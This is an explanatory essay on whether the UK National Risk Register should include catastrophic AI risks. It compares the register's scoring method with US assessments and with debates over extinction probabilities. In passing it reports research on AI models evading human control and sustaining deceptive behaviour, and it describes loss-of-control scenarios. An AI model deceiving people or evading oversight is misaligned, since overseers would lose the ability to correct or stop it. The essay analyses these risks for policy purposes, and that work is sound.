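# Should catastrophic AI risks be included in national risk registers?

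## What is a national risk register, and how does a risk get into it?

A national risk register is a government's list of the most serious emergencies that could hit the country, with an estimate of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Emergency services, local authorities and companies use it to decide what to prepare for. The United Kingdom has published one since 2008, with entries ranging from floods and heatwaves to terrorist attacks and a nationwide power cut. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that misuse or failure of advanced AI kills very large numbers of people or does comparable harm. Whether it belongs on a national register depends a good deal on what the register is for and how governments choose its entries.

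The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the UK government's classified internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The public National Risk Register (NRR) is the external version, according to the government's page for the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July. The two differed in structure and method for years, until the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) became the first edition to follow the NSRA directly. Officials still withhold some sensitive material and merge other risks into groups, so a risk may be in the NSRA even if it is missing from the NRR.

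Both documents are for planning, not forecasting. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) calls the 2026 edition "a planning tool" and not a prediction of future events. The government picks a range of risks that represent the wider landscape, rather than trying to list everything that could go wrong. It then prepares for the consequences those risks share, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or loss of power, so that stockpiles and response teams built for one emergency can be used in another that was not listed.

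### From proposal to published entry

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning from the centre of government, identifies risks for the NSRA by consulting other departments, the devolved administrations, government scientists and outside experts. Each risk then has an owner, usually a department, which has to assess it.

The owner begins by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, the severe but plausible version of the event that the assessment will score. The scenario should be "challenging yet plausible", according to guidance for risk owners published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), because without a common standard the government might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Under the guidance, owners must base the scenario on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets and historical precedent. Precedent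 is only one of these options, which matters for any event that has never happened. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Worse floods are imaginable, but the method excludes highly unlikely extremes to keep preparations proportionate.

The government then estimates the scenario's likelihood, which is the chance that it happens at least once within a set period. That period was two years at the time of the inquiry behind the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). In the assessment it finished in autumn 2022, the government lengthened the period to five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and natural hazards, saying it could judge these with confidence further ahead. It kept the period at two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks. The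 same split applies in 2026 because, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), malicious threats can change much more quickly.

Assessors also use different evidence for the two kinds of risk. For an accident or a natural hazard, the risk's owner relies on data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, analysts assess the intent and capability of hostile actors and the vulnerability of their targets, then convert that assessment into a single percentage so that both kinds of risk can be placed on the same scale.

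The owner scores the risk's impact from 0 to 5 in each of seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. These scores are combined into one overall impact score, which depends mainly on the most severe consequences. The assessment focuses on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

Each risk receives separate scores for likelihood and impact. The table shows the likelihood bands, which are the same in the 2023 and 2026 publications, and sample impact bands from the 2023 edition.

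| Score | Likelihood: chance within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: casualties | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | over 2,000 | tens of billions |

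(The small overlaps between casualty bands are in the original.) A risk with a likelihood score of 3 is about five times as likely as one with a score of 2, and the bands for deaths widen at about the same rate. The top impact band has no upper limit, so an industrial accident that killed 1,100 people and a plague that killed a million would both score 5 for deaths.

Departments do this scoring themselves. Outside specialists from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge it, looking for gaps and inconsistencies and pointing out where the evidence is uncertain. By mid-2025 the government had set up five standing expert groups to do this, with three more to follow. Each score also has a confidence rating, which the 2023 register shows as lines extending from the risk's dot on the chart.

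Officials plot the results on a matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, so that planners can compare risks as different as a wildfire and a bank failure. In the published version, they may group several sensitive risks under one number and plot their average scores. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, for instance, appear only as smaller, medium and larger-scale groups.

The 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. The July 2026 update added seven risks, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure and on police systems, and dropped the disruption of Russian gas supplies because Britain now relies on them less. Since the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials have reassessed risks more regularly, so they can add a new risk without waiting for a complete overhaul of the NSRA.

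### How a pandemic scores

Before Covid-19, for example, the government built its pandemic scenario around an influenza-like illness. Afterwards it wrote a more generic scenario to reflect a broader range of possible diseases. In the 2026 version, an unknown pathogen, which the World Health Organization calls "disease X" in its planning, causes illness in up to half the population and strains health and social care for several years.

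The government puts the chance of this at 5–25% within five years, a likelihood score of 4. If the chance is the same every year, that is roughly 1–6% a year. Terrorist and cyber attacks are assessed over two years instead of five, so an attack with the same score would be about two and a half times as likely in any given year.

The pandemic easily qualifies for its impact score of 5. Around 34 million people would fall ill, and if one in every 34,000 of them died, the toll would be about 1,000, the edge of the top band. In the 2026 matrix, the pandemic is in the same square as the failure of water infrastructure, whose impact score the government raised to 5 after further analysis of how badly it would disrupt essential services. The UK government's narrower *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which covers health hazards, uses a similar method, with a worst plausible scenario and two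 scores from 1 to 5.

Planners can then work from the scenario. The Department of Health and Social Care has been writing a respiratory response plan and a pandemic strategy, and the government scheduled a national exercise, PEGASUS, for autumn 2025 to test the country's preparations. But an entry can fail because nobody acts on it or because its scenario is too mild. The House of Lords committee pointed out that a pandemic had been in the highest priority tier of security risks for a decade before Covid-19, and that the country was still plainly unready. The committee also noted that the government had once projected 100 deaths from a novel infectious disease.

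### Acute and chronic risks

Since the 2022 assessment, the NSRA and the NRR have covered only acute risks, meaning distinct events such as a flood or an attack that call for an emergency response. They leave out chronic risks, however serious. These are longer-term challenges that cause harm gradually and can make acute risks more likely or more severe. Climate change is the standard example. It damages the economy over decades and makes floods and wildfires more frequent.

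The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It first appeared in July 2025 and describes 26 risks, including the use and growing capability of AI. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios for loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain it. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis pointed to the AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

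The methods also differ. Officials judged that probability-based assessments work less well for systemic, enduring problems, so chronic risks have no likelihood score and do not appear on the matrix. Instead, the analysis summarises the current position and explores possible futures, drawing on workshops and existing government scenarios. It also lists examples of mitigation, with a warning that these may not represent current policy. The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans the next one before the end of this Parliament.

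An acute entry carries more obligations. It has a scenario for planners to rehearse and a lead department responsible for it. Catastrophic risks get further arrangements, which the UK government (2025) described in an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry. The Cabinet Office co-chairs boards that examine departments' plans and can refer problems to a committee of ministers. It has also written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out roughly when it should take over the response and what data it would need. The government plans to hold large national exercises every year from 2026 to 2030, giving priority to risks whose impact scores rise substantially. A minor acute entry gets much less, so for AI the impact score would matter nearly as much as inclusion.

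Classifying a risk as chronic has some practical effect. At every update of the NSRA and NRR, the owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with their own and make them worse. For example, the department that owns a cyber attack entry has to consider how AI affects its estimates. But the chronic classification does not make anyone responsible for planning for an AI emergency in its own right.

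### Which AI events are at issue

The debate concerns a few different kinds of event. In mass-casualty misuse, a person, group or state uses AI to help kill on a large scale, for instance by getting advice on how to make and release a pathogen. An AI-enabled attack on infrastructure targets the power grid, the water supply or a hospital network, and the disruption causes deaths. Loss of control needs no human attacker. The Cabinet Office, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), describes it as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". That description would include a brief, harmless escape, but a candidate for the register would have to be much worse, with systems that people could not quickly stop and that did damage on a national scale.

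For misuse and infrastructure attacks, AI mostly worsens emergencies that the register already lists. An engineered pathogen would fall under the biological attack entries, and if it spread widely, hospitals would face conditions very like the pandemic scenario. A cyber attack on a water company is a listed risk whether or not AI wrote the code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the new entry on police systems covers compromised prosecutions, danger to staff and disruption that could last for months. These effects would be much the same with any kind of attacker.

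AI changes the estimates for malicious risks by making hostile actors more capable. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), describes a case from February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack with stolen passwords. In November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Cyber chief* (2026), warned that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the same period over which the NSRA judges malicious risks. If the NCSC is right, the existing method can register the change, provided the owners of the relevant entries keep their scores up to date.

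Loss of control is harder to fit under an existing risk. Elsewhere, the government adds a scenario to a listed risk if the new one would have substantially different impacts or need significantly different planning, which offers a rough test here. A loss-of-control incident might well end in a blackout or a payment system failure. Both already have plans, and an official who believes in planning for common consequences could reasonably rely on them. But if the AI systems that cut the power were still running, somebody would also have to find them and shut them down, probably with help from the company that built them and perhaps from foreign governments. Planners preparing for a storm or a failed substation have no reason to prepare for that.

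The Cabinet Office said in October 2026 that a major incident involving AI agents (systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision) could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are set up to handle. It also said that responding would take new expertise and capabilities. By the government's own account, then, at least some AI emergencies would need significantly different planning. The Cabinet Office has put the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, to work on how to respond.

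## How has the UK register treated AI?

The government acknowledged AI as a risk in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions of the register but never gave it its own scored entry. Over the same period, ministers went from describing AI mainly as a source of misinformation and economic change to planning for emergencies caused by AI agents.

### 2023: named but not scored

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) mentions AI in the foreword, in a passage on chronic risks and in a separate boxed note on the subject, but does not include it among the 89 risks that make up the register proper. Some press reports said the government had listed AI as a threat for the first time, while others said it had dropped AI from the list. Both readings have some basis in the text.

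The passage on chronic risks describes AI as "another risk being examined by the government", with implications for both chronic and acute risks. It gives two examples, neither close to a catastrophe: AI could increase harmful misinformation and disinformation, and the country could become less competitive if it handled the technology badly.

The boxed note on AI caused most of the confusion. It appears with similar notes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, under a sentence introducing them all as chronic risks "previously found in the NRR". A reader could reasonably conclude that AI had been removed from the register. The government says it did remove organised crime, after redefining it as chronic. But the AI note mentions no earlier entry, and the policies it cites date from 2021 or later, so officials must have written it after the previous edition came out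 in 2020. Most of the note is about policy, including a promised global summit on AI safety and a new central team to monitor AI risks.

The register discussed AI but gave it no score for likelihood or impact, so reports that AI had been listed for the first time were right only if a discussion counts as a listing. Other reports said AI had been dropped, which was true of chronic risks as a category. The government had taken them out of the scored entries to make the register easier for emergency planners to use.

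The government promised a separate process for chronic risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, responded that this process should look 15 to 25 years ahead and include extreme risks, meaning those of low or unknown likelihood that would cause a national or global catastrophe. The government published the results nearly two years later.

### The 2025 register and the Chronic Risks Analysis

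The UK government published the next edition on 16 January 2025 and changed little for AI. It cut the boxed note but repeated the 2023 passage word for word, so AI was still a risk "being examined". It also listed 11 key changes to the register's entries since 2023, on subjects from wildfires to oil trade routes, but none concerned AI.

The only substantive addition was a list of the chronic risks the government had identified, including AI. The analysis behind the list was still classified, and readers outside government could not see it for almost six months.

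When the *Chronic Risks Analysis* came out in July, its AI entry ran to four pages. In it the UK government concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and covers a wide range of harms:

- biased decisions, breaches of privacy and disputes over copyright
- fraud, child sexual abuse material and convincing disinformation
- "data poisoning", in which attackers corrupt the material a model learns from
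- job losses that could reduce tax revenue
- greater inequality and energy use

The entry touches on catastrophic misuse only briefly. A diagram links AI to seven other risks, two of them acute, because frontier AI could help design bioweapons and organise more sophisticated cyber attacks. The entry does not describe what such an attack would look like or how many people it might kill.

The entry does not mention loss of control, in which people cannot stop an AI system. Its closest remark is that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. In the part on longer-term uncertainties, officials consider how many jobs AI will displace and whether an arms race will make international agreement harder.

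The entry also gives no likelihood or impact score, as is the case for all chronic risks. Instead, the government suggests that organisations combine several chronic risks into a scenario and work through its effects over a period of one to 20 years or more. In its own example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, while a shortage of skilled staff leaves many firms unable to defend themselves.

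Participants using this method could come up with a catastrophic scenario, because the guidance tells them not to limit themselves to what seems likely. It also warns them against overly dystopian thinking and suggests asking about the upside if the discussion becomes too bleak. That is sensible advice for a business planning its next decade, but the method doesn't require anyone to write down the worst plausible AI event, as the owner of an acute risk must.

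### The July 2026 register

The Cabinet Office counted seven new risks in the 2026 edition, but its announcement and the official guide together name eight. Perhaps one is a new scenario for an existing risk and was not counted separately. The table lists all eight, with any connection to AI that the government drew in those two documents.

| New risk | Stated connection with AI |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attackers' use of AI; dependence on vulnerable technology |
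| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Attackers' use of AI |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Attackers' use of AI |
| Disruption of data infrastructure | Dependence on vulnerable technology |
| Digital resilience failure | Dependence on vulnerable technology |
| Interference in democracy | None |
| Major disruption of the criminal justice system | None |
| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | None |

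AI is not on this list and had no entry in 2025, so it has none in 2026. In the guide, the UK government again gives AI as an example of a chronic risk.

AI therefore appears in the 2026 material mostly as something that makes other risks worse. The guide explains that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and more efficient and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. It also says that advances in technology, including AI, have left the country reliant on systems with weaknesses. It does not repeat the link between AI and biological attacks that officials drew a year earlier in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

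The combined entry for cyber attacks on infrastructure has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3 in the 2023, 2025 and 2026 matrices. These unchanged scores are weak evidence that AI has not increased the risk. A likelihood score of 4 covers anything from 5% to 25%, so the estimated chance could have more than quadrupled without affecting the score. The entry also averages several risks, so a sharp rise in one of them might not change the combined scores.

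The scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks did change. In 2025 the largest attacks had the same likelihood score as a total failure of the electricity transmission system, but in 2026 they had a lower one. The impact score for medium-scale attacks rose from 3 to 4. The guide says only that further evidence has strengthened several assessments of terrorist and state threats, so readers cannot tell how much weight officials gave to AI. A drawback of treating AI purely as an influence on other risks is that outsiders have little way to check the analysis, however thorough it may be.

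Digital resilience failure is probably the new entry closest to an AI accident. It draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, does not require an attacker, and scores 4 for both likelihood and impact. Planners could use it to prepare for an AI system that breaks down and causes essential services to fail. It would be less useful for a system that keeps working but does things its operators cannot stop.

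### Is the chronic label enough?

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the February 2026 question about adding loss-of-control scenarios to the register (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Jarvis neither agreed nor refused to add them. He cited the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and said the government keeps the register's risks under review so that it has the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. He also said the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

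Citing the *Chronic Risks Analysis* does not help much, since its AI entry never discusses loss of control. The department's register is a better answer. It means officials had already written scenarios of this kind by February 2026, so material for a national entry existed in some form. But Jarvis did not say whether the scenarios were detailed enough to score, or whether anyone outside the department used them for planning. Local emergency planners work from the NSRA and the NRR.

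A second question, put to the science department on the same day, was about how the government coordinated preparations for loss of control. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied in March that many experts took the possibility seriously. He described AISI's research into whether models are becoming able to evade human control and how inclined they are to act against their developers' intentions. He also cited a programme distributing up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems aligned with human goals. He did not name any mechanism for coordinating departments. The research may well make an emergency less likely, but it does not determine who would take charge if one occurred.

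There is a reasonable case for labelling AI a chronic risk, because much of the harm it does is gradual and a single acute entry could hardly cover everything from biased hiring to bioweapons. The system for chronic risks has also become more demanding. In an earlier answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change*, the government said it "encouraged" policy makers to consider them at each update of the register. By July 2026, the owners of acute risks were required to do so.

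The October 2026 announcement makes it much harder to argue that this is enough. By then, Cabinet Office officials were working out how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. An event that needs an emergency response is acute by the government's own definition, even if the technology behind it is a chronic concern.

Listing AI as a chronic risk is no reason to leave out an acute entry, because the government already uses both labels for several other subjects. For example, it classes changes in the nature of terrorism as a chronic risk and a bomb in a public place as an acute one. Cyber security, animal diseases and plant pests also appear in both documents.

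Climate change is the best precedent for the government's approach. It has no acute entry of its own, but the register covers the floods, heatwaves and wildfires that it makes worse. The same approach could work for AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks, but not for loss of control, which has no obvious equivalent in the register.

Even so, many of the October measures are the kind of long-term policy that suits a chronic risk, and these can go ahead without a register entry. Ministers will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to better protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including loss of control. They will also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and will support work on AI verification (checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems).

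The plans for responding to an emergency are less developed. The Cabinet Office did not announce the measures that a high-impact acute entry would bring, such as a reasonable worst-case scenario, a lead department or a national exercise. The announcement is still a clear change from March, when Narayan answered a question about preparedness with a list of research. Seven months later, Narayan warned that the country had to prepare for serious incidents and told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control.

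In November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* criticised the government's planning more broadly. The committee said that the government appeared complacent and that its plans were largely out of date. It also said the plans deal with a power cut, a cyber attack or a biochemical hazard one at a time, but not with several emergencies that happen together or trigger each other. It cited the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who had said that AI was "supercharging" risks from cyber attacks to biological weapons.

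The committee's point about simultaneous emergencies is especially relevant to AI, because AI could make several attacks more likely at once. Planners who look at each risk score separately could then underestimate the combined danger, even if every score is correct. A short AI entry on the matrix would not fix that. A scenario in which AI agents disrupted power, payments and communications together would be more useful, because departments would have to decide whose problem to deal with first. The committee also wants the law to require companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests, which could include such a scenario even if the register did not.

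## Can a risk without precedent be assessed alongside floods and pandemics?

The United States has tried to assess unprecedented risks alongside familiar ones. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of the gravest risks to humanity. The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the risk of human extinction. Both thresholds are far higher than that of the UK register's top impact band, which starts at just over 1,000 deaths.

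Congress asked for numerical expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately, and for similar estimates for each threat where these were "reasonably feasible and credible". The department also had to list threats of very low likelihood, forecast whether the risk would rise or fall over ten years, and explain what limited its ability to judge. The first report was due within a year and another is due every ten years, which is slow for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The Act's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and threats from "emerging technologies". They don't name AI, but officials chose it as the technology to assess.

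Congress also required a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe, and a national exercise to test it. The strategy must cover catastrophes that knock out several levels of critical infrastructure for a long time. Most of it would be the same whatever the cause. British planners work in a similar way, preparing for the consequences that different emergencies share.

### How the American assessment rated AI

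The department gave the work to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded research centre run by the think tank RAND. The resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on six hazards. The department released it around the end of October 2024 (Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*, 2024), about ten months after the deadline.

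The researchers searched for work published between January 2013 and September 2023. They then asked the same questions about each hazard, covering its causes, its consequences, the quality of the evidence and what people could do about the hazard. The consequences included deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of human capabilities. The table gives their main findings.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
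|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
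| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades and tipping points | Increasing |
| Pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones or laboratory accidents | Increasing |
| Supervolcano | About every 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions happen, limited on when and where | Constant |

AI has the weakest evidence of the risks compared, because there is no past AI catastrophe to study. In one of the main databases, the search found 88 papers on AI and only 16 on supervolcanoes, but geologists can study past eruptions.

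Willis and colleagues regard AI mainly as something that makes other risks worse. For example, a faulty warning system might convince a leader that a nuclear attack was under way. Software for designing drugs might propose toxic molecules, although someone would still have to make them. They found no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humanity within 30 years, and considered the likelihood over a century unknowable.

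They also chose not to centre the assessment on probabilities. The evidence was too thin for several of the hazards, and they doubted that even a structured survey of experts would help with the newest ones. They thought a single number for each hazard would hide too much, because an asteroid strike and an AI failure come about in such different ways. They therefore included AI with the other hazards but did not measure them all on the same scale.

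Their advice on planning is harder to reconcile with including AI in a register. They recommend ordinary emergency plans where the evidence is adequate, and scenario planning, games and exercises where it is not, as with AI. In their list of possible measures, they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the routes to disaster are so uncertain, yet planning a response is a large part of what a register is for. But the same list includes keeping the ability to modify or roll back AI systems that go wrong. Using that ability in an emergency would in effect require a response plan, because somebody would need the authority to act and would need to know how.

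An executive order that President Donald Trump issued on 18 March 2025 gave officials 240 days to develop a National Risk Register that would identify and quantify natural and malign risks to national infrastructure and the people who use it. The results were to inform federal budgets and investment by states and companies. The register's subject is narrower than the survival of civilisation, and it requires the kind of quantification that Willis and colleagues had largely avoided. An AI-enabled cyber attack fits the order's wording more easily than an accidental loss of control over AI, which is neither natural nor, in the usual sense, malign.

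### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than the RAND team in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement, but that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons for AI, but neither helps much in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Nobody has recorded a civilisation-ending asteroid impact either, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate from these to the frequency of large ones, whereas AI has no equivalent theory.

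That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction in other fields, was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

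Track records cannot settle the disagreement either. Suppose two forecasters always know an event's true probability, but one of them never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet the two would have nearly identical scores, because few events are that rare and each exaggeration barely changes the score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take around 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with another.

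Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against using an extinction probability to justify restrictions on AI development, which is their target, but weaker against a register entry. They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom and favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A plan for shutting down AI agents that have escaped control restricts nobody and could be useful in a much smaller failure.

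The register also requires less precision than the tournament did. Spreading each of those forecasts evenly over the years to 2100 gives a rough five-year likelihood. The 12% estimate becomes about 0.8%, which scores 2. The AI experts' median becomes just under 0.2% and the superforecasters' about 0.02%, so both score 1. These very different forecasts fall into two neighbouring bands, partly because the lowest band has no lower limit and so doesn't distinguish a remote risk from a nearly impossible one. Disasters that kill thousands are more likely than extinction, so a realistic scenario might well score higher.

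British officials already score events that nobody can predict reliably. Willis and colleagues say it is impossible to estimate accurately whether a particular person, group or country will start an attack, yet officials still score terrorist attacks for likelihood in the register. The comparison with AI is limited, because analysts of terrorism can use past attacks and current intelligence, while nobody has a comparable record of AI systems getting out of control and causing damage on a national scale.

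A risk without precedent is better described by a range than by a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A third is a reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you know of only one star among the six sides, and there could be as many as four. Lohn calls the lower figure, one in six, belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The upper figure, four in six, is plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The difference between them is ignorance, which here comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

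The same treatment shows that a probability alone can mean little, because it leaves out how much evidence is behind it. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have solid evidence, with a quarter of it pointing towards catastrophe and the rest against. Or the expert may have almost no evidence, with 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A quarter of the available evidence points to catastrophe in both cases, but a minister should treat them very differently.

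Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against. The Cabinet Office could do this and keep its matrix. The register's confidence ratings already show some uncertainty as lines through the dots on the matrix, but a line still implies that the dot is in about the right place. Lohn's method does not create any evidence, however. If an analyst decides that an expert is 30% reliable, for example, that figure can be as much of a guess as the expert's own estimate.

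### One scenario for many routes

A single reasonable worst-case scenario cannot represent everything that might go wrong with AI. Willis and colleagues discuss nuclear escalation, engineered pandemics, environmental damage, financial and infrastructure failures, and the loss of human control, and they warn that AI's many uses make its risks hard to generalise about. If officials wrote a scenario about a pathogen, planners might learn nothing useful about a runaway software agent, and might still feel that they had dealt with AI.

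This is a real danger, but the register faces it with other subjects too. After Covid-19, for instance, officials had to make its pandemic scenario more general. In 2021, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 National Security Risk Assessment. The Academy's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* describes a scenario as one significant but plausible way a risk could appear, which planners can use to judge its impact. On that view, a scenario does not have to represent every version of the risk. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register*, the review's findings contributed to changes in the 2023 assessment and register, so the method can be revised.

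Willis and colleagues use storylines, accounts of how a disaster would unfold step by step, to make it easier to see which steps are well understood and where somebody could intervene. They also suggest testing a set of measures against many different scenarios and choosing the ones that hold up reasonably well across all of them. For the register, this points towards separate scenarios for misuse and loss of control rather than a single entry called "AI", with other scenarios tested but not included in the register. It is only a weak reason to leave AI out altogether.

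### Do speculative entries crowd out known harms?

Officials have limited time, and AI is already hurting people. The American assessment cites a study in which facial-analysis software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. It also describes faulty predictions of reoffending that led to people being wrongly denied parole. Officials might do more good by fixing one of these problems than by rehearsing for the escape of a superintelligent system.

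Ranking risks by probability multiplied by harm makes the problem worse, because if billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% chance seems to outweigh almost everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the extreme version of this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. A government that set priorities this way would focus mostly on whichever disaster had the least evidence and the largest imagined death toll.

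The register does not allocate money that way, though, and it would not list biased software in any case, because officials treat that as part of a chronic risk. An acute AI entry would compete mainly with other emergencies for planners' attention, and how much it took would depend on the scenario. Emergency services can do nothing useful about human extinction, but they can rehearse for a week in which hospitals and payment systems are failing and nobody is sure which software to trust. Much of that preparation would also help with an ordinary cyber attack.

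### What a matrix does to a very large risk

Even perfect estimates can mislead once officials turn them into scores. Suppose that, over the same period, event A has a 25% chance of killing 1,500 people and event B has a 0.1% chance of killing 2 million.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,500 | 2,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 375 | 2,000 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
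| Impact score for deaths | 5 | 5 |

Expected deaths are an event's probability multiplied by its death toll. By that measure, B is more than five times as serious as A. On the register's matrix, however, both have the same impact rating and A is rated three steps more likely, so A looks clearly worse.

The ranking is wrong mainly because the top death band is open-ended. Both sets of bands widen about fivefold at each step, so adding the two scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying chance by deaths. If the death bands continued in the same way above 1,000, B would score 9 for impact and 10 in total, which would correctly place it above A, with 9. Because impact is capped at 5, B's total is only 6.

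In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He found that matrices are particularly unreliable, and can do worse than chance, when the most severe events are also the least likely. Catastrophic AI risks would be among these severe but unlikely events if sceptics are right about their likelihood.

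A sceptic would answer that B's 0.1% is a guess, perhaps from a few worried experts, whereas A's figure might come from decades of records, and that multiplying a guess by 2 million only makes it look scientific. This objection has some force, because B's expected toll falls below A's if B's chance is under about 0.019%, or one in 5,300. The 0.1% estimate would only have to be about five times too high, and participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed by far more than that.

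But a guess can be too low as well. If the true chance were 0.5%, B would account for 10,000 expected deaths. The matrix doesn't resolve this, because it gives B the same likelihood score at 0.15% as at 0.001%. If officials distrust the estimate, showing how wide the range is would be more honest than leaving B at the bottom of the chart.

The government has a partial defence because it uses the matrix to help planners compare risks, not to calculate expected losses. It also makes special arrangements for catastrophic risks, so an event like B could get serious attention despite its low likelihood score, but only if someone has put it on the list.

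### How much has the evidence changed?

Willis and colleagues searched databases on 11 September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Their finding that there was little evidence on AI risk now describes an earlier period.

Some of the evidence that has appeared since is experimental. Lohn cites evidence of models keeping up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, and an analysis in which models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. These results provide some data where there was little, but they are several steps removed from a catastrophe. Lohn points out that the nuclear simulations resembled the two-sided rivalry of about 1958 to 1962 more than today's world, and that nobody knows how far leaders would defer to a machine's advice in a real crisis.

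Expert opinion has also become more specific. Respondents to a 2026 expert survey put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for many areas of AI risk. The register uses the same five-year period for non-malicious risks, and a 10% chance would score 4 for likelihood, the same as the pandemic. Willis and colleagues cite older surveys that asked machine learning researchers about the chance of extremely bad outcomes in the long run. The median answer was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the questions differ too much from those in the 2026 survey to show a trend.

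Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not be persuaded, since they think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers. People who fear AI may be more willing to answer, and averaging the replies does not remove that bias. Still, the newer survey has one advantage over forecasts for 2100, because its respondents will find out fairly soon whether they were badly wrong.

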